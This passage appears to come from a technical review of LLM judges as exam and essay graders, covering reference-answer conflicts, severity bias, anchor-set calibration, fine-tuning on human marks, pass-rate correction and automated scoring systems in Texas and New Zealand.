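Lee and colleagues argue that a judge given a reference answer should follow it even when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. This makes sense because facts change after a model's training, correct answers can differ between countries, and some tests use invented facts on purpose. A course may also teach a convention that other courses don't.

But a human examiner who found "126" in the answer key would probably suspect a misprint and ask its author. The judges in this test could not ask. Overruling an absurd reference may be good judgement when the purpose is to find out what a student knows, but it is a fault when the purpose is to apply someone else's standard. The judges also lost little accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts, where a reference is most likely to be newer than the model's knowledge.

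GPT-4o's marking of the science questions doesn't suit either purpose. When the reference answer was false, the model failed 86% of the answers that matched it and 85% of the true ones.

A marking scale can also set the cost of departing from the reference. The Thai Bar Council's scale for legal essays, which *NitiBench+* (2026) includes in its judges' prompt, gives up to 10 marks for the conclusion and the reasoning together:

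| Reasoning | Conclusion matches the reference | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 9 to 10 | |
| Good | 7 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Acceptable | 5 to 6 | |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Unusable | 0 to 1 | 0 |

A well-reasoned answer whose conclusion differs from the reference loses between three and six marks but still scores higher than one with the right conclusion and unusable reasoning. Graders using this scale therefore can't give zero to every answer with a different conclusion or full marks to every answer with a matching one.

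Even with a scale like this, examiners can disagree widely about how many marks to deduct for an omission. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 for that reason, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 and Gemini gave it 6. The models agreed with one another much more closely than the examiners did, but a single answer isn't enough to tell which of them was too strict.

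### Correct answers missing from the reference

Tests that treat the reference as the truth can't show when a judge rejects correct answers because the reference omits them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people look up the facts instead. They used answers to trivia and other short factual questions from a public collection whose labels depend on agreement with the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

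Language models that were given only the references repeated this error. On 26 correct answers that the collection labelled incorrect, their average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for models that were also given relevant facts. A judge that had to mark 624 answers right or wrong by the references rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed a grader, FactForm, that trusts a match and investigates a mismatch. It works in four steps:

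1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note of the relevant facts. It doesn't see the answer, so the answer can't influence the search.
2. A model fills in a form stating whether the answer is equivalent to a reference, more specific, less specific, partial or different.
3. A program gives 1 for an equivalent or more specific answer. For any other, it gives 1 if the note supports the answer and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, a less specific answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6, while a different one gets 0.75, 0.5 or 0 depending on the model's own knowledge.
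4. If the answer includes a false statement about the thing the question asks, the program cuts the score to a quarter. The result makes up 90% of the final score, and the model's own estimate that the answer is correct makes up the rest.

The table compares FactForm with other graders on new answers, 384 of which people had marked correct or incorrect. All the model-based graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

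| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average score lost on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program requiring an exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Program looking for the reference within the answer | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Model with references, right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Model with references, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FactForm without the facts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

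FactForm deducted half as much from right answers as the five-point judge did and gave wrong answers no more credit. Its advantage came from correct answers that were missing from the references. On answers that the collection labelled correct, the simple right-or-wrong judge was more accurate. The advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of judges given only the references.

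A perfect version of FactForm would have an accuracy close to zero on the false references in Lee and colleagues' test. It would cut the score of an answer that matched the false reference to about a quarter, because that answer would be a false statement about the thing the question asks. It would give the true answer full marks if the note supported it. Both verdicts would be wrong by Lee and colleagues' standard, which requires a grader to follow the reference even when it is false. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, want a grader to accept a correct answer that the reference omits.

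The two standards also conflict over vague answers. If a question asks for an exact date and a student gives only the year, FactForm gives 0.85 when its note doesn't settle whether the year is enough. Thakur and colleagues' rules count the answer as wrong. A grader that passes it is therefore lenient under their rules but nearly right under FactForm, so an instructor has to decide how precise an answer must be before anyone can measure a grader's severity.

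### Equivalence rules and several references

FactForm's form counts an answer as equivalent to the reference if it uses an abbreviation, another spelling or different units for the same quantity, or if it is more precise but consistent with the reference. Without the facts, the form still reduced the average loss on right answers to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the judges that had only references. This suggests that clear rules can make a grader less strict with right answers without making it much more lenient with wrong ones. But the form also let the model use its own knowledge and gave partial scores to uncertain cases, so the rules may account for only part of the gain.

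In Thakur and colleagues' older tests, detailed guidelines on vague answers, extra information and unnecessary words slightly improved the best judges' agreement with humans. Most of the weaker judges agreed less well with humans when the prompt was longer.

Listing several acceptable answers should reduce wrongful rejections, but the order of the list can affect the verdict. When Thakur and colleagues shuffled the references into three different orders, judges were more likely to pass an answer if the matching reference came early. The larger models mostly gave the same verdict each time, while most of the smaller ones were less consistent.

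An instructor can check a grader by submitting the reference answer as a student's answer. Some of Thakur and colleagues' judges rejected answers copied word for word from the references. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, has graders mark the correct reference solution, one written for a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The three results show whether a grader gives high marks to the reference and low marks to fluent legal writing that doesn't answer the question.

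### Marking without the reference

Without a reference answer, a grader has one less reason to reject an unusual answer but also loses a check on wrong ones. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference, 11 of 12 models became less accurate, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 79%. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they could give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference.

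The effect of a reference answer may depend on how many good answers a question has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. A judge with the reference averaged 92% accuracy across right and wrong answers, compared with 65% for a judge with neither the reference nor any relevant facts. Some of this gain was easy to achieve, since the correct answers repeated the reference. On summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

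Programming exams have many acceptable solutions. Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution from the prompt for KAUST's computer-vision exam but kept the rubric and the list of scorable items. Gemini Flash-Lite's average bias went from −1.78 to +3.30 marks out of 35, so the average student gained about five marks. Its mean absolute error rose by only about 0.8 because the model went from too strict to too generous.

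The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was far too strict when given the reference answer, with a bias of −7.35 marks and an error of 7.49. Removing the reference reduced its error by 3.12 marks, and Habibullah and colleagues suspect that the model had been comparing students' code too closely with the reference solution. But on the machine-learning exam, removing the reference raised its error by 0.16. The model was already one of the most accurate open-weight graders on that exam, so it had much less excess strictness to correct. Results on Olympiad proofs were also mixed. Without the reference and the marking scheme, graders became milder in one study and stricter in another.

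Habibullah and colleagues didn't measure how the models marked valid but unconventional code, so the five extra marks from Flash-Lite may have gone to students with good solutions of their own, to students with wrong code, or to both.

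## Trials of methods for matching human marks

Changing the prompt can replace one bias with its opposite, as it did for Flash-Lite. An instructor who has human marks for some of the work can measure the error before trying to correct it. Most methods researchers have tried either adjust the model's marks afterwards or train the model to mark differently.

### Three ways to use an anchor set

The instructor has the model mark the anchor set, compares its marks with the human ones, and works out a rule to apply to the rest of the class. The simplest rule adds the same offset to every mark: the average human mark on the anchors minus the model's average. Another fits a straight line,

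corrected mark = a + b × model's mark

with a and b chosen to make the squared gaps on the anchors as small as possible. If b is above 1, the line spreads the marks out, and if it is below 1, it pulls them together. Percentile matching replaces each of the model's marks with the human mark at the same rank. If 30% of the anchors got 5 or less from the model and 30% got 6 or less from the humans, a 5 becomes a 6.

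Suppose humans mark four answers 9, 7, 4 and 2. Two graders each mark these answers two marks too low on average, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.

| Grader | Marks | Offset of +2 | Fitted line | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly strict | 7, 5, 2, 0 | 9, 7, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 4, 2 |
| Strict and compressed | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 9.1, 6.7, 4.3, 1.9 | 9, 7, 4, 2 |

The offset removes all of the first grader's error. It leaves the second grader's mark for the best answer two points too low and its mark for the worst answer two points too high, so the MAE falls only to 1.5. The line, −2.9 + 2.4 × the mark, removes nearly all of this compression.

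The fitted line and percentile matching do so well in this example because the second grader puts the answers in the same order as the humans, and because each rule is tested on the same answers used to fit it. The two rules behave differently when a grader gets the order partly wrong, as real graders do. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) points out that percentile matching ignores which human mark belongs to which answer. If a grader marked at random, percentile matching would give its marks the same spread as the humans' marks, but they would still be random. A fitted line would have a slope near zero and give every answer roughly the average human mark. The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) partly avoids the problem with percentile matching by first fitting a regression that combines the model's scores on separate criteria, then matching percentiles.

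### Results on the Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tried all three rules on 200 random splits of the ENEM essays, each time setting aside 400 essays for testing and drawing the anchors from the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap, in points out of 1,000, averaged over the twelve models.

| Correction | Anchors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 191 |
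| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Line | 100 | 154 |
| Percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Sunkavalli planned this test after registering the main study and treats it as exploratory. The 95% intervals for the offset (148 to 173) and the line (142 to 167) overlap too much to say which is better.

It is easy to work out why more anchors helped so little. Let g be the standard deviation of the gaps between a model's marks and the human marks. An offset estimated from n anchors has a standard error of g/√n, so on new essays

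RMSE ≈ g × √(1 + 1/n)

With g at 159, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, the same values as in the table. Even unlimited anchors would leave an error of 159. But using ten anchors is riskier than it appears from the table, because their offset has a standard error of about 50 points and any mistake in it shifts every mark in the class in the same direction. With 100 anchors the standard error is about 16.

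After the offset is removed, the models and human markers still disagree substantially about particular essays. Some of this disagreement comes from the models and some from the practice websites' markers, whose single marks contain errors too. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the human average would produce an RMSE of about 180. The uncorrected models did worse than that, and percentile matching did hardly any better.

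Most of the poor result with percentiles would remain even with unlimited anchors, although Sunkavalli blames overfitting. The models' marks had an average correlation of 0.515 with the human marks, which had a standard deviation of 180. Marks with that correlation and the same average and spread as the human marks have an RMSE of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177. The best possible linear fit has an RMSE of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154. Both figures are within a point of the results.

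The line reduces error by pulling the marks closer together. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply that a typical model's marks had a standard deviation of about 137 points, which the best line would shrink to about 93. A department that wants the smallest error would therefore give even fewer very high and very low marks than the uncorrected model does. To give the usual number of top grades, it would have to accept larger errors on individual essays.

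A curve can correct faults that a line can't, but it needs more human marks. Morandi compared a line with a small neural network on scores from 1 to 5. With 100 anchors, their average errors did not differ significantly. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 and the line's was 0.359. Morandi estimates that a line stops improving after 30 to 50 anchors. The test used an artificial judge with a bend built into its scores, and GPT-4's scores instead of human marks as the standard, so it doesn't show how often real graders need a curve.

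All these rules depend on the anchors resembling the work to be marked. An offset measured with one rubric may be wrong for another, since a rubric's format affects severity.

### A correction that uses essay length

Rangel and Davalos corrected marks on the ASAP 2.0 essays, which run from 1 to 6, by learning where each human mark begins on the model's scale. They found five cut-points on a set of anchors, adjusted them one at a time to make QWK as high as possible, and tested them on the remaining essays. They also tried a formula that combined the average mark of the three best models with the logarithm of the essay's length in words. In one run it was

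score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average mark + 1.39 × log(words)

One 610-word essay had a human mark of 5. All three models gave it a 3. The formula gave it about 3.7, which passed three of the five cut-points and became a 4.

| Basis of the corrected mark, with 100 anchors | QWK on new essays |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models | 0.621 |
| Length alone | 0.688 |
| Three models and length | 0.758 |

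The best single model had a QWK of 0.604 before any correction. The cut-points lowered this slightly, and with 400 anchors it recovered only to 0.601. Nearly all of the models' marks are 2, 3 or 4, and a cut-point moves every essay with a 3 together, so it can't separate a good 3 from a poor one. Averaging three models produces marks between the whole numbers, so the cut-points can separate more of the essays.

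Adding length raised agreement to 0.745, the level of two human raters, and 25 anchors were enough for a QWK of 0.716. Rangel and Davalos also tested the formula on each of seven essay questions after fitting it on the other six. Agreement averaged 0.74 and was 0.70 or above on five of the seven questions.

These are good results for essays whose writers didn't know the formula. Students who knew that length raised their marks could pad their essays. The formula also depends on human marks rising with length, so it would probably help very little on work like the British psychology essays, where longer essays got hardly any higher marks.

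### Repeated marking and separate criteria

Averaging a model's marks over several runs reduces only the variation between runs. For Sunkavalli's models, this variation had a standard deviation of 43 points, and averaging three runs reduces it to 25. The RMSE of 191 comes from averages of three runs. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 194 for a single run and about 189 for the average of unlimited runs.

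Nine of the twelve models met Sunkavalli's standard of reliability with one run: 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no variation between runs. The other three needed two runs. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the best model's average of three runs was further from the human marks than the two human raters' marks were from each other.

Habibullah and colleagues also found no benefit from marking the same work repeatedly. They had Flash-Lite mark the computer-vision exam five times at each of three temperatures. At a temperature of 0, all five marks were identical and the MAE was 3.38 out of 35. Averaging the five marks at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 gave slightly larger errors of 3.51 and 3.60.

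Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models mark 125 ENEM essays with five calls per essay instead of one, giving each competency its own call so that no mark could influence the next. Halo fell in five of the six models, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Lower halo doesn't guarantee better sub-scores, since a grader that chose each one at random would have no halo. An instructor would still have to compare the sub-scores with human ones before using them to tell students which skills to work on.

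### Checking a new version

A correction fitted to one version of a model may not work for the next. Sunkavalli tested a check for version changes in which the old and new versions mark the same anchor essays and a paired t-test compares their marks. With 20 essays, the check detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. It gave a false alarm in 4% to 6% of trials with no change.

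The exception was the 19-point shift from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Across the five pairs of versions, the differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. Even with a standard deviation of 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7, and the check detected the shift 99% of the time.

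Monitoring QWK instead is less efficient. It detected the largest change, from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, in 77% of trials with 20 essays and 93% with 50. A fall in QWK also doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

Without correction, that change would make a class's marks appear to drop by 133 points even if its writing had stayed the same. Correcting each version with its own offset, estimated from 100 anchors, removed the drop on average. The error remaining in a single use had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, much less than the 16 points for one version's offset. If both versions mark the same anchors, the human marks cancel out of the comparison, which would explain the difference. The check requires the old version's marks, so instructors should save them while they still have access to that version.

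### Fine-tuning on human marks

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Habibullah and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They used about 3,900 training examples from 80% of the students in each of KAUST's two exams. Each example was one student's answer to one question, with the average of the two human marks as the target. They trained one adapter for each of five open models and tested it on answers from the other 20% of students, 114 from the computer-vision exam and 208 from the machine-learning exam.

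| Model | Computer vision, before → after | Machine learning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 → 1.84 | 6.48 → 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 → 1.89 | 7.70 → 3.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 → 1.75 | 8.60 → 3.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.29 → 1.88 | 4.66 → 3.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.99 → 2.01 | 12.30 → 3.37 |
| Human floor | 2.83 | 5.19 |

*MAE in marks, out of 35 for computer vision and about 65 for machine learning.*

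There is little room left for improvement. If the two humans' errors are independent and normally distributed, a grader who always gave the true mark would have an MAE of half the floor, which is about 1.4 on the first exam and 2.6 on the second.

Habibullah and colleagues also ran their paired third-grader test, which measures how far the model's mark is from each human's, averages the two distances and subtracts the gap between the humans' own marks. A lower result is better for the model. If the humans give 20 and 26 and the model gives 24, the model is on average 3 marks from the humans, who are 6 marks apart, so the result is 3 − 6 = −3. If both humans give 24 and the model gives 26, the result is 2 − 0 = +2. The model therefore benefits when the humans disagree, and does worse when it departs from a mark they agree on.

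Averaged over the students, the result was clearly below zero in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, which means the model disagreed with the humans less than they disagreed with each other. In the tenth, the model did about as well as a human. On the machine-learning exam, the averages ranged from −0.94 to −1.13 marks. On the computer-vision exam, the intervals for two of the four results below zero ended just short of zero.

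The models learned more than to add or subtract a fixed number of marks. Before training, Llama's average was 5.5 marks too low on the computer-vision exam and 9.6 too high on the machine-learning exam, so a fixed correction learned on the first would have made the second worse. Yet training Llama on the computer-vision exam alone reduced its error on the machine-learning exam from 12.30 to 5.02. Before training, Llama had also given students similar totals on the computer-vision exam, with a standard deviation of only 2.1. After training, the five models' totals had standard deviations of 7.3 to 7.5, close to the humans' 8.0.

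The students in the test set had answered the same questions as those in the training set, so an instructor with a new exam would not get results as good as those in the table. When models trained on one exam marked the other, the average MAE was 3.57 on computer vision and 5.36 on machine learning. Both errors are much lower than before training but still above the human floors. Gemma became slightly worse on the machine-learning exam.

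Fine-tuning also nearly removed the models' sensitivity to harsh prompts. Before fine-tuning, the strict preamble raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error from 4.06 to 23.81 on the computer-vision exam. After fine-tuning on both exams, none of the three harsh preambles raised any model's error by more than 0.32 on either exam. The lenient preamble still raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's error by 1.02 marks on one exam and 1.81 on the other.

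Putting two marked examples of each question into the prompt takes much less compute than training, and it also reduced error. The untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 4.50 to 3.34 on the full computer-vision class and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the machine-learning class. Gemini models marked these examples, so the method passed on a better grader's judgement instead of using human marks directly.

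### Training on planted errors

Human marks for proofs are scarce, so Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce training examples. They gave it a competition problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme and a target mark for each item in the scheme. The model wrote a flawed proof that should earn exactly those marks, then criticised and revised it until it passed two checks in a row or reached a limit of five rounds. Experts marked 50 of these proofs. Their mark matched the intended one for 67% of the proofs and was within one mark of it for 83%.

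Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on these examples and tested them on proofs with planted errors, marked from 0 to 7.

| Model | Material in the prompt | Bias | RMSE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reference and scheme | +3.23 → +0.27 | 4.00 → 2.08 | 0.02 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Reference and scheme | +1.54 → +0.77 | 2.98 → 2.10 | 0.36 → 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Neither | +0.63 → +0.39 | 2.52 → 2.40 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
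| Qwen3.5-27B | Neither | −3.40 → +0.21 | 4.12 → 2.50 | −0.11 → 0.06 |

The last row shows that a model can have little bias and still agree poorly with human graders. Without a reference or scheme, training removed nearly all of the larger model's severity, but its QWK of 0.06 is hardly better than chance. Its marks were about right on average but barely distinguished better proofs from worse ones. The training and test proofs came from the same competitions, so the gains might be smaller on new problems.

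### Arguing for every possible mark

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve marking without training. A model asked directly for a mark may give the first plausible one, so their method has it write a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a mark and its justification are from 1 to 5, and the method rescales this rating to between 0 and 1.

Ratings vary, so the method tests the promising marks more than once. It treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit", named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. After testing each mark once, it repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

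average rating + c × √(2 × ln t / N)

Here t is the number of the current round, N is how often the method has already tested that mark, and c, set at 0.25, controls how strongly the method favours marks it has tested less. Suppose that after one test each, a mark of 5 has a rating of 0.75 and the next highest, a mark of 3, has 0.50. The method tests 5 again. If the new rating is 0.50, the average for 5 falls to 0.625. In round 10 the value for 5 is then 1.00 and the value for 3 is 1.04, so the method tests 3 next. It stops after 16 rounds.

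The table compares this method with the most common mark from 16 ordinary runs, on the 48 proofs with errors planted by hand.

| Model | Bias, ordinary → bandit | RMSE, ordinary → bandit | QWK, ordinary → bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 → −0.60 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 → +0.34 | 2.50 → 1.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 → +0.20 | 3.05 → 2.65 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
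| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 → −0.98 | 3.04 → 2.15 | 0.30 → 0.57 |

The three generous models improved clearly. Having to consider the case for a low mark may lead them to give flaws more weight. But Qwen overshot and became almost a mark too strict, and DeepSeek's severity hardly changed. Kimi's bias nearly disappeared, but it still made large errors in both directions, and its RMSE stayed at 2.65, compared with 1.09 between the two human experts' marks. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which many courses don't have for every task.

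### Correcting a pass rate

When a grader marks answers only right or wrong, an instructor or researcher may want to know what share of them is really right. The grader passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, so its observed pass rate is

observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

The true-pass rate is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Both can be estimated from an anchor set. Rearranging gives

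true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Suppose a grader passes 55% of a class's answers, and the anchors show that it passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The true share of right answers is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50. Out of 100 answers, the grader passed 45 of the 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. The formula corrects the class's result but not any individual student's, because it can't identify which 10 wrong answers were passed.

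Subtracting an offset of 0.05 would have given the same answer here, but it would fail on a stronger class. If 80% of the answers were right, the same grader would pass 76%. The offset would lower this to 71%, but the formula gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula stays accurate when the true rate changes, provided that the grader's error rates on right and wrong answers match those on the anchors.

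That condition often fails because a false-pass rate depends on the kind of wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, passed vague trivia answers much more often than ones that named the wrong thing. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem when judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 on the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the worse one look better, with an interval that excluded the true value.

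The correction also becomes unstable when the true-pass and false-pass rates are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If the difference is 0.7, an error of 0.02 in the observed rate changes the result by about 0.03. If it is 0.1, the same error changes the result by 0.20. When the two rates are equal, the grader's verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined. An observed rate below the estimated false-pass rate gives a negative result, a sign that the error rates don't fit the class or that the anchor set is too small.

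Even a fairly good grader needs many anchors. For a very large class, Lee and colleagues' analysis gives

standard error = √(T² × p(1 − p)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × f(1 − f)/m₀) / (p − f)

where T is the estimated true rate, p and f are the true-pass and false-pass rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers among the anchors. In the example, 100 of each give a standard error of 0.036, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57. Taking 200 answers at random and using only their human marks would give almost exactly the same interval, so the model's verdicts on the rest of the class would add practically nothing.

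Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human votes alone. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

Fiedler had better results in simulations with an estimator called PPI++, which combines both sources:

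estimate = human pass rate on the anchors + λ × (model's pass rate on the other work − model's pass rate on the anchors)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary offset. The method chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, so it relies less on the model when the model grades poorly. The anchors must come from the same group as the work to be marked, because anchors from a group with a different true rate would bias the estimate, as they would with an ordinary offset.

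## Effects on pass marks, rankings and marking in use

How much harm a grader's severity does depends on what people use the marks for. An average error of 160 points out of 1,000 may be tolerable in feedback on a practice essay, but not in an exam with a pass mark.

### At the pass mark

Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays and compared Amazon's Nova Lite with the human marks. Nova Lite was the strictest of the cheaper models, marking essays 148 points too low on average. The table gives its wrong decisions as shares of all essays, before correction and after three corrections fitted to 100 anchors.

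| Correction | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Fitted line | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Percentile matching | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Passing every essay unread would have been more accurate than using the uncorrected model. At least 56% of the essays earned a passing mark from the human graders, so passing them all would have been wrong for at most 44%.

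Uniform severity can't explain all of these failures. If the human marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180, taking 148 points off every mark would wrongly fail at most 32% of the essays, whatever the pass mark. The rest must come from disagreement about particular essays, including any extra harshness towards good ones.

The offset matches the average human mark but not the human pass rate, so it passes more essays than the humans did. Percentile matching copies the human distribution, so it wrongly passes about as many essays as it wrongly fails, but it left larger errors in the marks. A department that has to report a pass rate might prefer percentile matching, while one that thinks failing a good student is worse than passing a weak one would prefer the offset. With either method, about a quarter of the essays get a different result from the human markers', though some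 of these differences may be the human markers' mistakes. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass/fail decisions alone.

Two trained raters marked each essay in one English set, so the models can be compared with a human rater. Sunkavalli took the second rater's marks as the standard, with a pass mark of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The first rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays. The uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%. The median bias on this set was only about −1.2 marks, but the average human mark is just over 4, so losing one mark would fail a large share of the essays.

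### One year's class against the next

A school that tracks its results over time has another problem, because the provider may replace the model between years. A change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would produce a false fall of 133 points. That is 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, enough to move an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd if marks follow a bell curve. A change from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would produce a false rise of 125 points, which the school might attribute to its teaching.

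Even after each Sonnet version is corrected on 100 anchors, the remaining error has a 95% range of about 13 points either way, so a school couldn't confidently tell a real change smaller than that from an error in the correction.

ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) found that New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, intends to retrain its marking program before each major round of its national Literacy Writing test, but has no facility for marking with an earlier version. That makes it harder to have the old and new versions mark the same scripts.

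Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, found that the program marked 0.51 below human markers on a 16-mark scale in the second round of 2025 and 0.29 below in the first round of 2026. The shift between rounds is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Dong and Darr can't say how much of it came from retraining, because the questions, students and choice of scripts also changed.

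### Rankings

Severity does less harm when only the students' ranking matters. If one model marks a whole class and takes the same amount off every essay, the ranking doesn't change. But if Llama 3.3 70B marked half the class and Sonnet 4.6 the other half, the second group would lose an average of 219 points relative to the first.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes how the models rank as graders, by estimating each model's severity on half the Brazilian essays, subtracting it from the marks on the other half, and comparing the models' QWK before and after. Of the 66 pairs of models, 16 changed places, and the largest reversal was .029. When Sunkavalli randomly shuffled the corrections among the models, reversals reached about .107, so the real ones were well within what chance could explain.

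This result is weak evidence that severity does not change the ranking. The test could detect only reversals larger than about .11, and the gap between the best and worst models on the full set of essays was only .20. Someone choosing between two models with similar QWKs could still pick the wrong one because of severity.

### Systems that already mark exams

Most of the large public marking systems with published details are programs trained on human-marked answers to predict the mark a human would give, rather than chatbots given a marking prompt.

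| System | Type of program | Share that people also mark |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, STAAR | Scoring engine that uses measures of writing quality and meaning | about 28% |
| New Jersey, 2026 tests | Scoring engine, not generative AI according to the state | about 25% expected |
| Massachusetts, MCAS essays | Trained on human-marked essays, type not named by the state | 10% in grades 3 to 8, all in grade 10 |
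| New Zealand, Literacy Writing | Language model trained to give marks, not to write text | about 30% |

The New Zealand program is a borderline case because it uses an older and much smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) identifies the model as DeBERTa-v3-large. A large language model only screens the scripts for safety problems and off-topic writing.

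Because these programs learn from human marks, they learn roughly how severely humans mark. The New Zealand program's bias of −0.29 is about an eighth of a standard deviation, whereas Sonnet 4.6's bias on the Brazilian essays was more than one standard deviation. The results for prompted models therefore don't apply directly to these systems.

Texas has an explicit limit on severity. The state's contractor flags any question on which the engine's average score differs from the human average by more than 0.15 standard deviations, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, that limit would be roughly 25 points. Only Nova 2 Lite, which marked 23 points too low, would meet it.

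Some strictness in Texas comes from fixed rules. An essay gets zero without a human reading it if it has eight words or fewer or is mostly copied from the question or passage. Under the rubric, any essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for language conventions.

In spring 2024 the Texas engine marked 9.7 million answers, and it was the only marker for about 72% of them. People also marked a random tenth and the answers that the engine flagged as unusual or uncertain, and their marks always took precedence over the engine's. In the random sample, the marking of every question met the contractor's standards.

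Dallas's school district was less satisfied and asked the state to re-mark 4,600 tests from 2024. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that about 44% of these got higher marks after a person read them. The district paid $50 for every test that didn't improve, so it had good reason to send only those that looked too low. The 44% therefore shows that the engine misjudged some essays, but not how often it did so. Both results can be true, because an engine can be right on average and still be wrong about many individual essays.

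The stakes in Texas are high for schools as well as students. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that the state has taken over school districts because of low scores on these tests, and that using fewer human markers saved about $9.8 million. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told schools that since December 2025 the state has automatically re-marked essays by students within one point of the next performance level. This could help students whom a harsh mark left just below a boundary, but it doesn't check whether students just above one were marked too generously.

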